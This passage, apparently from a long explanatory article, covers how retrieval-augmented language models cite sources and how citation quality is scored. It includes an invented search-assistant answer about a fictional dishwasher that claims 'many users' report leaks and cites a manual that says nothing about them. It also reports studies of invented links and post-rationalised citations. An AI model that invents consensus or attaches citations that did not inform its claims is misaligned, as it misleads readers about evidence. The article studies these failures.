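# How retrieval-augmented language models misattribute claims, overstate evidence and invent consensus

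## How a system turns retrieved documents into a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer a question using documents fetched for that question, in addition to what the model learned in training. On its own, a language model produces text by predicting one token (a short word or a piece of a word) after another, and it can draw only on information from before its training ended. It has no information about a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news, which are examples from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026). Retrieval supplies the missing text and lets the system attach citations, so that a reader can open the page behind a sentence and check it.

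Citations do not guarantee that the answer represents its documents fairly. A link may lead to a page that does not contain the claim. The answer may also present an author's tentative remark as settled fact, or describe a report that originated with one person as something "many users" agree on. These errors can occur even when the documents were written honestly and the search worked well.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under this name. They connected a pretrained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks, most of them 100 words long. They called what the generator had learned in training its parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the index its non-parametric memory.

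By 2026, much ordinary web search uses this method. Google, which also calls it "grounding", uses it for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, and for AI Mode, a version of search for longer and more detailed questions. In its remedies ruling in the Google search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described AI Overviews as using a language model to summarise the search results retrieved. Google says AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode over 1 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok also run web searches. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long cited report, use the method most heavily.

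### From the question to the answer

People rarely phrase a question the way a useful page phrases the answer, so many systems begin by rewriting it into one or more search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the first results, the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's variant, query fan-out, issues several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also produces searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

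Some systems go further and have the model draft a hypothetical answer, then search for text that resembles it, on the reasoning that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. Tang and colleagues see a risk in this because the model made up the draft, and the search will match it whether or not anything in the documents supports it. They add that a bad rewriting gives the user a weaker answer with no sign that anything went wrong.

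Next the retriever, the component that searches, scores texts against each query. Sparse retrieval looks for exact words, which suits proper names and model numbers. Dense retrieval compares vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the query and the text, so it can find a paraphrase. Many systems run both and merge the rankings. In the dense retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of a document *z* given a question *x* is proportional to exp(d(*z*) · q(*x*)), where d(*z*) and q(*x*) are the two vectors and the dot is their inner product. The formula has no term for whether the document is accurate or where its author got the information. Google's features also use its search engine's quality systems, but a plain RAG system that searches a folder of files may have little to rank them by except how well they match the query.

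A second model often reorders the best candidates. At this point the system may also remove duplicates, choose documents that cover different aspects of the question, and favor recent or specialist sources, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

The model often receives only part of a document. A **passage** is a piece of a document placed in the model's input, and one document can yield several. The **retrieved set** is all the passages the model is given for one question. A company running RAG over its own files usually cuts them up in advance and ranks the pieces, whereas a web assistant ranks pages first and then takes text from them. As Tang and colleagues observe, a fixed-length window can break off in the middle of a thought, and a finding may then reach the model without the caveat that followed it.

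Putting the passages in front of the model takes very little machinery. In the set-up of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system joins the five best-scoring passages in document order, puts them under a line asking for an answer based on the context, and adds the question. The 2020 design was more elaborate. In one version of it the generator worked from one document at a time, and the system added up the results:

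P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

The sum runs over the top-ranked documents, so each document has an explicit weight in the final answer. When a system puts all the passages in one prompt, which Tang and colleagues describe as the default, it no longer assigns these weights, and nobody can tell from the finished text how much each passage contributed.

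The model then writes the answer token by token. Each prediction can draw on the passages in the input and on the model's **parametric knowledge**, meaning what it can state from its training without any retrieved passage. The resulting text doesn't show which of the two it came from. In the common design where the model writes its own citations, it generates the citation markers as part of the same text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses a prompt with one numbered document, which reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question about Uganda's capital. The prompt tells the model to put a [1] straight after anything it takes from the document, and to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant. The model generates the [1] by the same process as the word "Kampala", and in this basic design no later step checks one against the other.

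The surrounding software turns the markers into links. OpenAI's guide for developers describes citations that include the page's address, its title and where in the answer they apply. xAI, the company behind Grok, reuses the original number when an answer cites the same source again. OpenAI also keeps a separate list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A reader who follows every link in an answer may therefore miss pages the model consulted.

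A deep research agent repeats these steps, sometimes for several minutes, in an order that nobody fixed beforehand. The model's output determines whether it searches again, what it searches for and when it stops. OpenAI's reasoning models can run a search, open a page, or look for something within a page. Tang and colleagues distinguish an agent from a pipeline by what controls the sequence rather than by the number of rounds, since a designer can also program a fixed loop. In an agent, the first pages found influence the later queries and therefore the rest of the retrieved set.

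Each step can fail while the others work. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, an essay on evaluating these systems, gives examples: the rewriting changes the question's meaning, the retriever misses the document that matters, or the model ignores a good passage and adds a detail that appears in none of the retrieved passages. The list of sources under the answer looks the same in every case.

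### Truth, support and strength

Someone reading a cited answer can ask three questions about a sentence, each of which needs its own answer: whether it is true, whether the cited page contains it, and whether the cited pages together justify stating it so firmly or presenting it as so widely shared.

A **claim** is a single checkable statement in an answer. One sentence can contain several, so it helps to work with claims rather than sentences. A passage **supports** a claim when a reader of that passage alone would agree that it makes the claim. Support depends only on the two texts, so a supported claim can still be false. If a manufacturer misprints a figure in a manual, the manual supports the wrong figure. A true claim can also carry a citation to a page that has nothing on the subject, so a reader who follows the citation can't confirm the claim there.

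A reputable source does not support a claim if it is about something slightly different. According to the essay, a government report may establish that a programme exists without showing whether it works. Researchers may have found only an association where the answer claims a cause. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is the right way to check support, and auditors do much the same when they score citation precision (how many citations support their claim) and citation recall (how many claims that need evidence have full support from their citations).

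A reader cannot settle the third question, how firmly to state a claim, by opening one source at a time, because the answer depends on the whole retrieved set. The reader has to know whether other passages disagree, and how many of the agreeing ones rest on their own evidence. A document's **origin** for a claim is the observation, study or person from which its evidence for that claim derives. Ten news articles about one experiment, for example, share one origin for the experiment's result.

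An **overconfident synthesis** states a claim more firmly or broadly than its sources do, or leaves out their disagreement. A **fabricated consensus** is a statement that many people or sources agree when the retrieved documents show only one or a few origins for the claim. "Fabricated" here does not imply intent to deceive.

A reader cannot tell from the text whether the model used the cited passage to produce the claim, or produced the claim from parametric knowledge and then added a citation that fits. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish citation faithfulness, which requires that the model used the passage, from citation correctness, which is possible even when the model added the citation afterwards.

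### An invented example: the Norvane 200

This example uses an invented dishwasher, the Norvane 200, and invented documents about it. A user asks a search assistant whether the machine leaks, and the assistant retrieves six passages, each from a different document.

| Passage | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum comment by one owner | "Mine leaked once after I moved house" |
| 2, 3, 4 | Three blog posts | Repeat the forum comment |
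| 5 | Laboratory test | Ten Norvane 200 machines tested, no leak found |
| 6 | Manufacturer's manual | 9 litres per cycle; no mention of leaks |

The assistant answers:

> Many users report that the Norvane 200 leaks [1][2][6]. The leak comes from the door seal. It uses 9 litres per cycle [6].

It reads well, and somebody choosing a dishwasher might reasonably act on it. Most of it is wrong or unsupported, in several different ways:

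- "Many users" is a fabricated consensus, since one owner wrote the comment and the three bloggers only repeated it.
- "Leaks" is an overconfident synthesis, since it turns one leak after a house move into a standing fault of the model.
- The first [6] is a misattribution, since the manual has nothing about leaks in it.
- The door seal appears in no passage, so that claim has no support in the retrieved set and most likely comes from parametric knowledge about dishwashers in general.
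- The answer omits passage 5, the only test in the set and the only evidence pointing the other way, which is overconfident synthesis again.

Citations [1] and [2] are harder to judge. The first sentence makes at least two claims, that the machine leaks and that many users have reported it. Passage 1 supports a weaker claim than either, that one owner's machine leaked once. A lenient checker would pass the citation because the passage and the sentence are both about a leaking Norvane 200. A strict checker would reject it because the passage doesn't support "many". The second citation adds a document but no new source, since all the information about leaks in the six passages comes from the owner or the laboratory.

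The manual supports the last sentence because it contains the figure of 9 litres. The repeated [6] means that the assistant is citing the same document again, correctly this time. Only a measurement would show whether the machine really uses 9 litres.

None of this proves that the Norvane 200 is watertight. The owner may well be telling the truth, and a laboratory test of ten machines is little evidence of what happens to one after a house move, so the test and the comment do not contradict each other. But a writer with the same six passages could have written: "One owner reported a single leak after moving house [1]. A laboratory test of ten machines found none [5]. According to the manual, it uses 9 litres per cycle [6]." This version does not cite passages 2 to 4, because the bloggers had observed nothing themselves.

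## How citations are attached, checked and scored

The assistant in the dishwasher example wrote its citation numbers as it wrote its sentences. Other systems attach citations afterwards or let the model write out a web address, and each method makes some mistakes more likely than others. The standard scores researchers use for citations can miss some of the worst faults in the Norvane answer.

### Where a citation comes from

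In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared two approaches, a model that cites passage numbers as it writes and a system that adds the citations afterwards. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), takes 1,000 questions from each of three collections. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts nine studies that reused the benchmark.

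In the simplest version, the model received five 100-word passages, an instruction to cite them, and two worked examples. In the version with later citations, the model answered only from what it had learned in training. A retriever then searched 100 passages for the one closest in meaning to each finished sentence, and the system cited it. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT gave about equally correct answers with and without the passages. Its answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers with them and 38.3% without. Citation recall differed far more, at 73.6% when the model cited as it wrote and 26.7% when the system matched passages afterwards.

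The model in that version had never seen the passages the system cited, so this does not show that later matching is a bad idea in itself. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, mention a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues in which the two methods had much closer results. Human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% for citations written during generation and 37% for citations added later. Retrieval had the largest effect on quality under both methods.

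A model can also write a web address from memory. Addresses have a predictable form, usually a site name followed by a few words describing the page, so a model can produce a convincing one for a page that never existed. A system that cites only from a fixed collection, or only pages it has opened, cannot make this mistake. Outsiders usually can't see which method a commercial product uses and have to infer it from the links.

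### What can be wrong with a citation

The table lists the possible errors roughly in order of how easily a reader would notice them. The examples are variations on the Norvane answer.

| Error | What the reader finds | Norvane example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | No page, and no trace of one | A link to a recall notice that nobody published |
| The link is dead | No page now, though there once was one | A link to the laboratory test after the laboratory took it down |
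| The page is on topic but silent | A real page about the right machine, without the claim | The manual, cited for leaks |
| The page supports only part of the claim | Some of what the sentence contains | The owner's comment, cited for "many users" |
| The page contradicts the claim | Evidence to the contrary, perhaps far down the page | The laboratory test, cited as evidence that the machine leaks |
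| The claim has no citation | Nothing to open | The door seal |

The uncited claim comes last because the reader has no failed link to notice, and a citation on a neighbouring sentence can seem to cover it. Software can find dead links without interpreting any text, but a person or a program has to compare the page with the sentence to detect pages that omit the claim, support only part of it, or contradict it.

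### Invented and dead links

Rao and colleagues counted dead and invented links in the answers of ten commercial systems. Other researchers had already collected these answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Rao and colleagues' software requested every address and counted it as dead if it returned an error or no response. They made an exception for error code 403, because publishers often use it to block automated visitors. They then searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for a saved copy of each dead address, which would show that the page had once existed. If the archive had no copy from any date, they classified the address as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed.

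| System | Addresses | Dead, total | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
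| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than ordinary search assistants, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, below the average for the search assistants, so the two agents differ more than the two types of system do. They suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, but they could not inspect either product.

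Whether a dead link ever worked hints at how the system produced it. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which fits a real search over a somewhat outdated index. The archive had never saved any of the dead addresses from the four GPT-4 models in the table, and Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without drawing on search results. The samples are small, though, with between 18 and 35 dead links for each model.

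The paper presents its rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds. This is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, which pushes the rate up.

A second part of the study tested three newer models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Dead links made up 9.4% of the addresses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. The researchers took these addresses from the search tools' records rather than from the written answers, so the figures include some pages that no answer cited.

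To reduce dead links, Rao and colleagues wrote a small program called urlhealth, which tests an address and checks the archive. They let the three newer models use it to test their links and replace bad ones while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. By their count, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. These figures don't quite fit with the rest of the paper, which also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were probably invented, more than the 0.6% total that should include them. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of the unclassified addresses from the earlier ExpertQA run in a real browser, 11% were dead.

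Urlhealth helps only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. Urlhealth also tests only whether a page exists, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a working page that does not contain the claim. Readers probably won't notice that error, though they would notice a dead link.

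### A test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition of support that later scoring schemes use. A statement *s* is **attributable to identified sources** (AIS) if the system supplies a set of source texts *P* with it and an ordinary reader would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

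The reader has to interpret *s* in its context and at a stated time. If a user has been asking about George Harrison's first solo album, the reply "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the reader tests that fuller sentence. Here the source gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date but not his age, and the statement still passes because the reader can work out his age from the dates. But a source with the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these are the three films.

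Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source out of the test. In the Norvane 200 example, "According to the manual, the machine uses 9 litres per cycle" clearly passes. "According to the forum comment, many users report that the machine leaks" passes only if the reader gives little weight to "many". Since the definition doesn't set a level of confidence, whoever runs the evaluation decides how strict to be.

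### Precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define the two scores in a form that human auditors could apply. They divide an answer into sentences and drop the few that need no evidence, such as a question to the user. They keep even "The Pope is Catholic", on the grounds that what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Then:

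Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need evidence

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. P is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both count toward P because combining sources shouldn't lower the score.

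Neither score is enough alone. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues combine the two scores into one, citation F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The Norvane answer has three sentences and four citations: three on the sentence about leaks, none on the door seal and one on water use. A lenient judge who ignores the words "many users" would score it very differently from a strict judge who requires the citations to support them.

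| | "Many users" ignored | "Many users" counted |
|---|---|---|
| [1] owner's comment | supports | does not support |
| [2] blog post | supports | does not support |
| [6] manual, for leaks | does not support | does not support |
| [6] manual, for water use | supports | supports |
| **Precision** | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Leak sentence | supported | not supported |
| Door seal sentence | not supported | not supported |
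| Water sentence | supported | supported |
| **Recall** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **F1** | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The strict judge rates the comment and the blog post as partial support for the first sentence. They get no credit, because the three citations together still do not show that many users reported a leak.

The lenient score can reach 100% while the answer still contains the invented consensus. Removing the mention of the door seal and the first [6] leaves "Many users report that the Norvane 200 leaks [1][2]. It uses 9 litres per cycle [6]." The lenient judge gives this answer 3/3 for precision and 2/2 for recall. A developer who used this score to improve the assistant would see steady gains but leave the most misleading sentence in place.

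A strict judge can miss the problem too. If the answer had cited the comment and all three blog posts, a judge who opened those four pages about a leaking Norvane might well accept "many users", unless the posts made clear that they were all repeating one comment. Neither judge penalizes the answer for leaving out the laboratory test, since both scores measure only what the answer contains and cites. An answer can therefore get a good citation score and still contain both of the larger failures, overconfident synthesis and fabricated consensus.

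### Letting a model do the checking

Human scoring is slow, so most research uses a model instead. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports that two auditors needed two and a half days to check one configuration of a system on 50 questions.

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Gao and colleagues use one called TRUE. Write φ(passages, sentence) = 1 if the model predicts that the passages entail the sentence, and 0 if not. A sentence counts towards recall if φ is 1 for all its cited passages joined together. A citation fails on precision if the sentence itself lacks support, or if the citation is irrelevant, which means that both of these hold:

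- φ(this passage alone, sentence) = 0
- φ(the other cited passages, sentence) = 1

So a citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without it. The Norvane answer gets the same scores under these rules as under those of Liu and colleagues: 3/4 and 2/3 if the entailment model overlooks the word "many", and 1/4 and 1/3 if it does not. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can miss partial support. A passage that supports only part of a sentence counts as irrelevant if another citation supports the whole sentence.

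Gao and colleagues also tried to cheat their own benchmark. A system that returned the top passage as its answer and cited it got almost perfect citation scores. They therefore also score fluency and correctness, since a copied passage doesn't read like a human answer.

The newer alternative is an **LLM judge**, a language model that is given the claim and the cited text and asked to decide whether the text supports the claim. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) print their instructions to the judge in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*. The judge must return a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the evidence directly supports every factual element of the claim. Read literally, "every factual element" includes a word like "many", but only a test can show whether a judge treats it that way.

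Researchers validate these checkers by having people label pairs of claims and sources as supported or unsupported, then measuring how well the checker reproduces the labels. Gao and colleagues report a strong correlation between their automatic scores and human judgments. According to Rao and colleagues, the developers of the CiteEval framework later found a correlation of only 0.22 between an entailment-based score and human ratings, against 0.73 for their own score. The CiteEval raters also considered redundancy, credibility and missing evidence, which an entailment model does not measure, so part of the gap comes from asking people a broader question.

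### Whether a good checker stays good

A developer who needs a checker will usually choose one that did well in someone else's validation. Ding and colleagues tested whether that is safe by running eight automatic scorers, ranging from simple word overlap to models trained for the purpose, on 1,610 human-labelled pairs from four datasets. The task in each dataset was to decide whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge on a smaller sample.

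They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported pair above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The table shows three of the eight scorers and the judge. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in the claim and the evidence, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | LLM judge |
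|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on short claims but close to guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore did best. No scorer fell within the 95% confidence interval of the top scorer on all four datasets, which was the researchers' criterion for being close to the best. That criterion is fairly strict, and MiniCheck would meet one that allowed a shortfall of up to 0.10. Results were similar in a further test on eight other datasets, with 7,336 pairs, where four different scorers each came first on at least one dataset.

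The entailment model may have failed on LFQA because the evidence there is long, averaging 321 words. The same model came first on HAGRID, where the evidence is short. Both sets have long answers, so answer length alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Ding and colleagues do not claim to have shown that long evidence is the cause. The failure does not extend to all entailment models, since another one with different training scored 0.72 on LFQA.

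Performance on other datasets was a poor guide to choosing a scorer. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it fell short of the best available by 0.17 on average. Using MiniCheck on every dataset fell short by only 0.04. They advise labelling a sample of one's own data by hand and choosing a scorer on that basis.

The LLM judge did not collapse as the entailment model did, and on ExpertQA it did better than any of the eight. It also cost about a hundred times as much, and its scores can vary from run to run. It returned no usable score for 15% of the pairs, which the table leaves out. Counting those as 0.5 lowers its results slightly, to between 0.71 and 0.89. The researchers also cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, so on LFQA the judge often can't have received all of it.

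Adding a second judge does not solve the problem, because two models from different companies can evidently share the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 pairs, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with each other at 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47. Some of that disagreement may come from the human labels, since every scorer did badly on ExpertQA. Either way, showing that a second model agrees with a judge does not validate the judge against people.

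The audit shows that comparing citation scores across studies is risky. If one study reports 80% precision and another 70%, using different scorers on different questions, the difference may come from the scorers. The audit covers only English texts and compares scorers pair by pair, so it does not establish that a different scorer would change which RAG system ranks first.

### Repairing citations

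Many bad citations can be fixed because the system also retrieved the right passage. Maheshwari and colleagues at Amazon examined four models' answers for facts that the cited document did not support. Depending on the model, between two thirds and nine tenths of these facts were in another retrieved document.

Their repair step runs after the model has written its answer. It splits the answer at the citations, compares each piece with every retrieved document, and replaces the citations with the best matches, keeping the number the same. The best cheap version scores each document as

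0.8 × words shared with the claim + 0.2 × relevance to the question

For one model, this raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to no repair and took about 15 milliseconds per fact. Asking an LLM to pick the source raised the share by 7% and took more than 1.5 seconds. For the model that already cited best, the word-matching method lowered the share from 14.9% above the study's baseline to 10.7% above it. These results come from 50 questions and mostly unnamed models, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

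Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, choose citations by testing what happens when the cited text disappears. For each statement *r*, the model proposes up to ten different sets of sentences to cite. If *C* is the whole context and *E* a proposed set, its score is

log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

where p is the probability that the model gives to writing *r*. A set scores well if the model would still write the statement from those sentences alone and would be unlikely to write it without them. Picking the best set raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of long documents, and additional training on the chosen citations brought it to 79.1. GPT-4o did the scoring, so the size of the gain depends on how well that judge works on those texts.

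Both methods pick new citations without changing the statement's wording. Rao and colleagues mention an exception, a system called RARR, which searches for evidence for each claim and revises the text where it finds no support. Without such a step, repairing the citations can make an invented consensus look better documented. The first sentence of the Norvane answer has three citations, and the Amazon method would still give it three. If it replaced the manual with another blog post, the lenient precision score would rise from 3/4 to 4/4, and the reader would find three pages about leaks that all go back to one owner.

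The SelfCite formula has a similar weakness when documents repeat one another. If the model cites only the owner's comment, removing it leaves three blog posts with the same story, so the statement stays likely and the score stays low. Citing the comment and all three posts should score higher, because removing them removes every mention of the leak. Chuang and colleagues designed the score to find the text that the model relied on, and by that standard all four documents may belong in the list, even though only one of the four authors saw a leak.

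## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every check in the previous section and still misrepresent where the model got a claim. Suppose the Norvane 200 manual was in the assistant's training data. The model could then produce "9 litres per cycle" without using the retrieved passages, and add [6] because passage 6 contains the same figure. The manual supports the claim, so the citation would still count in full towards precision and recall.

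Researchers call it **post-rationalisation** when a model states something it learned in training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree. This matters when the passage changes or the remembered fact goes out of date. If a redesigned Norvane uses 11 litres and the new manual gives that figure, a model that takes the number from the passage will write 11, but one that relies on its training may still write 9 and cite the manual. A company that corrects its documents expects the answers to change too, and a good citation score on the old documents would not have warned it that they might stay the same.

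Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation of a document *a* for a statement *s*:

- The system retrieved *a*.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the system retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's night-life. Citing the first document is correct, but the citation may still be post-rationalised. If the model cites the second because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both wrong and post-rationalised.

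Nobody can directly observe a cited document's causal effect on the model's statement, so Wallat and colleagues describe two consequences that experiments can test. If the model used the document, changing the relevant information in it should change the statement or lead the model to use other evidence. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

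### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of adding irrelevant text to the input. They gave Command-R+, which Cohere trained specifically for RAG, 1,444 questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. Command-R+ attaches its citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long, such as an actor's name. The researchers added one of these phrases to the end of a different document and ran the question again.

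Wallat and colleagues asked a model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where the name made no sense, and asked again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the original two. The researchers counted a citation like this as post-rationalised.

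| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had rated relevant but had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The researchers kept only the runs in which the new answer contained the phrase again, and dropped the others, roughly a third of the total.

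The paper's headline figure, that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, measured on documents it had rated relevant but originally left uncited. It is not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers, although the abstract can easily give that impression. The experiment also can't show that the answers came from memory. The model may well have read Weathers's name in the two genuine passages and then added a third citation because the words matched. The experiment does show that a few matching words are often enough for the model to cite a document, especially one on a related subject.

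Some of the doctored documents may have conveyed the claim. A passage about *Rocky* with "Carl Weathers" added at the end might reasonably suggest that he was in the cast. The peer-reviewed version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), checks this by giving the model only the doctored document. In the setting that produced the 57%, the model wrote the same phrase again in 21% of cases, compared with 41% when it received the documents it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a figure near zero for the doctored documents. They still conclude that most of these documents do not contain the claim, which seems fair given the gap. But even the original documents led the model to repeat the phrase less than half the time, so a test that relies on rerunning a question is quite noisy.

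Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from parametric knowledge should leave out the citation or list "model memory" as its source. The usual scores discourage this because a factual sentence without a citation lowers recall. A developer who trains for recall therefore rewards the model for finding some passage to attach.

### Inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, that produce the citation marker. They ran each question twice, once with a single document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a single document that contained an unrelated sentence of similar form. They then used activation patching, which copies a component's intermediate values from one run into the same component in the other. If the copy changes whether the model cites, that component has a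 causal role in citing.

They measured the model's preference for citing as the difference between its raw scores for two possible next tokens, the "[" that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence. The effect of a patch is

(preference after the patch − preference in the corrupted run) ÷ (preference in the clean run − preference in the corrupted run)

The clean run uses the relevant document, and the corrupted run uses the unrelated one. A value of 1 means the copied part alone fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means it has no effect.

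Citing depended on many attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and many MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. In the earliest layer, an MLP added information to the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the document. A signal of the match then appeared at "Uganda" in the question. Although the question had the same words in both runs, replacing the internal values at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation.

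Heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 add to the effect. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single component there typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Later components, including a head in layer 24, raise the score of "[" relative to the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss reasoned that if the model cited a document because it had used it, the internal representation of the answer ("Kampala") should be central to the decision to cite. That representation was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model cites largely because the same name occurs in the question and the document, through a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. This fits the Carl Weathers result, where matching words also attracted a citation. Their conclusion remains an inference, because they did not trace how the model produces the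 answer and so can't say how far the two processes overlap.

Intervening on these parts of the model also changed its citations. Multiplying the output of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Scaling down a set of necessary components to 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, a harder test that requires combining several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

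These interventions change how readily the model cites. Across the full set of simple questions, amplification produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. None of the experiments tests whether a restored citation is faithful, and a model that cites more readily could be post-rationalising more often.

### Changing the fact and asking again

The more direct test is to alter the document and see whether the answer changes to match. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this on a large scale. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. They classify the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard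 answers that contain neither number, about a fifth of the total.

When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, for example, one model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages. The citation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. When the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages.

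The main results come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, with 800 questions per model and five passages for each.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
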